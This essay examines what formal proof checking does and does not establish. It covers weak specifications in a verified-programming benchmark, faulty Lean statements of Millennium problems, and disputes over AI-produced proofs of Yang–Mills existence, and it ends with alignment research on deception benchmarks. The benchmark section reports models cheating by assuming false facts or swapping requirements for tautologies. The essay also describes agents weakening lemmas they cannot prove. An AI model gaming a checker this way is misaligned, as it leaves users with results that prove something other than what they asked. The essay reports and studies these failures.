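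One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s, starting with the ones digit, so [0, 1, 1] means 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The program must return a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two numbers. The specification's writer may not have noticed that this lets a program add any number of zeros to the end of its answer, since [0, 1] and [0, 1, 0, 0] both mean 2. Most users wouldn't mind, but a program that compared answers digit by digit would treat those two lists as different.

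Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks that at least one of nine models solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny, designed for verification | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with a verifier called Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The languages don't demand equally strong proofs. In Rust, a model also has to prove that numbers never become too large for the space allotted to them, as they could in Bentley's binary search. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so the problem doesn't arise. The models also date from 2025, and today's would probably do much better. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program is supplied and the model only has to help with the proof, the best single model's success rate had already risen from 68% in June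 2024 to 89%.

People wrote some of the specifications for earlier collections of verified programs. Language models wrote others from programming exercises or documentation for numerical software, and also translated specifications from one language into another. Of the 12,504 tasks in the full collection, 10,868 passed the researchers' checks. The largest source supplied 4,006 of those, all in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues left these out of the figures in the table because many had specifications so weak that a trivial program could meet them. GPT-5 solved 38% of the excluded tasks, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks.

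To check how many successes were real, the researchers picked five at random for each language and source, at most about 125 programs in total. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly. In about a quarter of the cases, then, the proof was valid but proved something other than what the original source required.

The proportion of weak specifications may be lower among all the tasks than among the solved ones, because a weak specification is easier to meet. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are weak, and a model solves all of those but only 200 of the other 900. Then a third of its successes are for weak specifications, although only a tenth of the tasks had them. Collecting AI-written programs and keeping only those that pass the checker favours weak specifications in the same way.

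The researchers also had to stop models from cheating. A model can assume something false, which lets it prove anything, or replace the requirement with one that is always true. Simple automatic rules caught both. These rules can't catch a weak specification, because a trivial program that meets it is a valid solution to the task as stated.

Adding a plain-English description of the task didn't help. In one set of Dafny tasks, 87.3% were solved by at least one model without the description and 86.6% with it. This isn't surprising, because a program counted as a success if it met the formal specification, so a model would have gained nothing by using the English to work out what the user wanted.

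### Statements that pass and mean something else

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate informal mathematics into a formal language. The checker will normally reject a proof that contains a mistake, but a mistake in the statement of a theorem may produce a well-formed statement of a different claim.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone could write this in two lines of Lean using its natural numbers, and Lean would accept it as a statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

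This mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail and may find out why. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, has contained several mistakes of this kind.

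| Problem | Mistake in the formal statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hodge conjecture | None of the geometric objects it covered had any points | The conjecture was true because there was nothing to check |
| P versus NP | Every problem counted as belonging to NP | P ≠ NP would have been easy to prove |
| Navier–Stokes | It asked for a proof that at least one of the official alternatives is true | One could prove it without studying fluids |
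| Yang–Mills | Nothing tied the theory to Yang–Mills | A two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence part |

The Hodge mistake is a larger-scale version of the empty list that counts as sorted. In P versus NP, the class NP should contain only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a faulty definition lets in every problem, NP includes some that no program can solve. These can't be in P, so P and NP trivially differ.

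The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Anyone claiming to have solved it has to say which one they proved, because the claim that at least one is true is close to the tautology that solutions to the equations either always exist or sometimes don't. OpenAI's proof establishes alternatives C and D, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that this is narrower than what the company announced.

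The collection's maintainers have repaired the statements for P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, and no longer accept solutions to their versions of the other two problems. They now ask anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that the new version isn't trivially true or false. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on someone thinking of the right test.

Long projects create more opportunities for error. If one agent slightly weakens a lemma it can't otherwise prove, the agents that build on that lemma may prove a weaker theorem. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, call a problem of this kind "statement drift". Their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, proving a theorem about quantum complexity. They worked from a shared plan under human supervision, with repeated reviews.

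The agents' version also differed from the published proof because some of the published conditions and error bounds were wrong and had to be corrected. The formal version has a better bound. So we can't measure the quality of a formalisation by how closely it follows the human text alone, and somebody has to decide whether each difference is a mistake or an improvement.

### What "checked in Lean" settles

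OpenAI's October release was a much larger test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing on average. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and proof checkers are good at catching such errors.

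Xena recommends first checking whether the theorem in the Lean code is the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to the paper might easily assume it did.

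*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the new methods in the release, gives another example. OpenAI's model proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can carry out any computation if a suitable outside force acts on it. One can choose a smooth flow of an incompressible fluid and define the force as whatever the equations leave unaccounted for, so that the flow obeys them by definition. The result is therefore interesting only if one also proves that the force is well behaved. The Lean code for this result covers only some lemmas.

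Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. He isolated the code on his computer in case it did something harmful, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

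The checker can have bugs, and Lean's developers reported a serious one in August 2026. Having several independently written kernels therefore helps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean checked the proof the next day and announced its "full confidence" in it.

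The length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard its statement is to check. The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state, and Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already contains a version that experts have examined. Axiom's theorem about finite groups is much harder to check because it lists all the groups, some of which are very complicated to define. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines, or only about one in every 7,700 lines of the project, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

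He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every mistake. If the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true if the list had an extra entry.

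### Making "exists" exact

The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions needed a much harder judgement. Yang–Mills theory describes fields like the one that carries the strong nuclear force. To make it manageable, mathematicians can replace space and time with a grid of points in a finite box. They then have to shrink the gaps between the points to zero, let the box grow without limit, and show that the results approach something that deserves to be called a quantum field theory.

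*Formalization of QFT?* (2026) points out that no definition of a quantum field theory is generally accepted. Mathematicians use lists of axioms instead. The official problem text, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, mentions the Wightman axioms, which describe quantum fields in ordinary space and time. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found axioms for a version in which time behaves like a fourth dimension of space. In this version, a theory is a probability distribution over all possible fields.

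*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to construct the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles never interact. It uses a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms.

| Axiom | Roughly what it requires |
| --- | --- |
| OS0, analyticity | Averages over the field change smoothly as we change what we measure |
| OS1, regularity | These averages don't grow too quickly |
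| OS2, invariance | Shifting, rotating or reflecting space makes no difference |
| OS3, reflection positivity | If a quantity depends only on the field at positive times, the average of that quantity times its mirror image at negative times is never negative |
| OS4, ergodicity | An average over a very long time equals an average over all possible fields |

The third of these properties, invariance, makes the theory compatible with relativity, and reflection positivity ensures that its quantum probabilities aren't negative. But a field that is zero everywhere at all times satisfies all five axioms. Its averages never change, shifting it does nothing, and the average in OS3 is a number squared. The axioms therefore can't fully define Yang–Mills theory. The definition also needs a condition that connects the object with Yang–Mills in particular.

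OpenAI asked five physicists to assess its proof. In their statements of 3 and 25 November, they explained what they were looking for but didn't list the axioms that the theorem had to satisfy. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

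OpenAI first offered a formal theorem as the test of its claim, but the committee found it "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Lean could check the proofs before and after this change, but physicists had to notice that the first theorem wasn't enough. In their earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues also described comparing the formal definitions with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and the Lean code with the informal argument.

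The committee accepted the result on 10 November, 15 days after OpenAI announced it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean code runs to about a million lines and the written proof to 1,147 pages, which the committee members did "not claim to fully understand". They could still accept the theorem because they needed to understand only its statement. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that a proof checker can't detect. Mint traces the proof's techniques to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s.

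*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the prize problem excludes such "weak existence". An example with ordinary numbers shows the weakness. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never settles down, but it does if we keep only every second term. A general theorem guarantees that any bounded sequence of numbers has an infinite selection of terms that settles down, but the limit can depend on the selection. Here it could be 1 or −1. Similarly, a compactness argument can show that some sequence of approximations to Yang–Mills theory has a limit without showing that all such sequences have the same limit. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove the limit for an infinite box is unique.

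The official text makes an exception if someone also establishes properties of the limit, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". OpenAI didn't prove that there is a mass gap (that the lightest particle has a mass above zero), so the dispute is about whether the other properties it proved are enough. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official text with Edward Witten, was on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". This counts against the objection, but a careful reader can still disagree with Jaffe and Witten about what their text means.

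OpenAI also claimed to have constructed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all the known particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) replies that OpenAI's theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If so, the claim would be badly misleading even if the proof were correct. The committee marked this material as unassessed when releasing it on 25 November.

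The physicist Vishnu Jejjala told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills proof shows what language models can do when somebody has specified the target and the criteria. He doesn't expect the same method to produce a theory of quantum gravity, because physicists would first have to choose the right principles. His colleague Jonathan Shock added that physicists haven't agreed on what needs to be proved. Researchers who want to prove that an AI is aligned have the same difficulty.

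### Alignment research with and without a score

Two experiments from August 2026 suggest how much an exact target helps. In the first, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents proposed ways to train small models, checked the scores and tried again. They had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much damage to the models' general abilities.

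Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that worked for all ten. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60% would therefore reach 94% with the agents' methods and 68% with the human ideas. The study drew on 28 experienced researchers, so the human baseline was strong. However, the comparison favoured the agents because it set their best ideas against the average human idea. The agents could also test their ideas repeatedly and keep whatever worked.

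The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations to look for bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents had reduced a broader problem rather than just finding ways to score well on particular benchmarks.

The other experiment had no such score for an AI to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had already judged the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which the researchers had reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would agree with the researchers' judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

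A score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely better than guessing. Its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and someone who guessed would do at least as well about 4% of the time.

The two experiments differ in more than the precision of their targets. The agents in the first could learn from many trials, but a model taking TASTE had to judge proposals without trying them out. One reader estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the best model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Even the experts disagreed with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, so a model may have lost points for some correct answers. A fairer comparison would give the same agents the same time and feedback on a precise task and a vague one.

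Still, the contrast supports part of the case for formalisation. Once Chen and colleagues had turned "deception" into scores, agents could work on it continuously and learn from their failures. Nobody could score "good safety research" without asking people to judge each proposal.

But measuring a property with a benchmark doesn't prove that a model has it, because the benchmark covers only its own questions. A theorem that the model never deceives anyone would have to cover every conversation and use a definition of deception that works in all of them. Chen and colleagues' further tests make it more likely that the improvement carries over to new conversations, but they still cover only a sample.

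The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. It recommends, among other things, that researchers map out what they can and can't measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if AI agents take over alignment research, they could produce convincing but badly mistaken arguments that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

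To prevent this, somebody has to judge whether a set of benchmarks covers what people mean by deception, and whether a proposed experiment would reveal what the benchmarks leave out. These judgements resemble the ones in TASTE much more than they resemble the search for a higher score. AI can currently speed up that search far more than it can help with the judgements.
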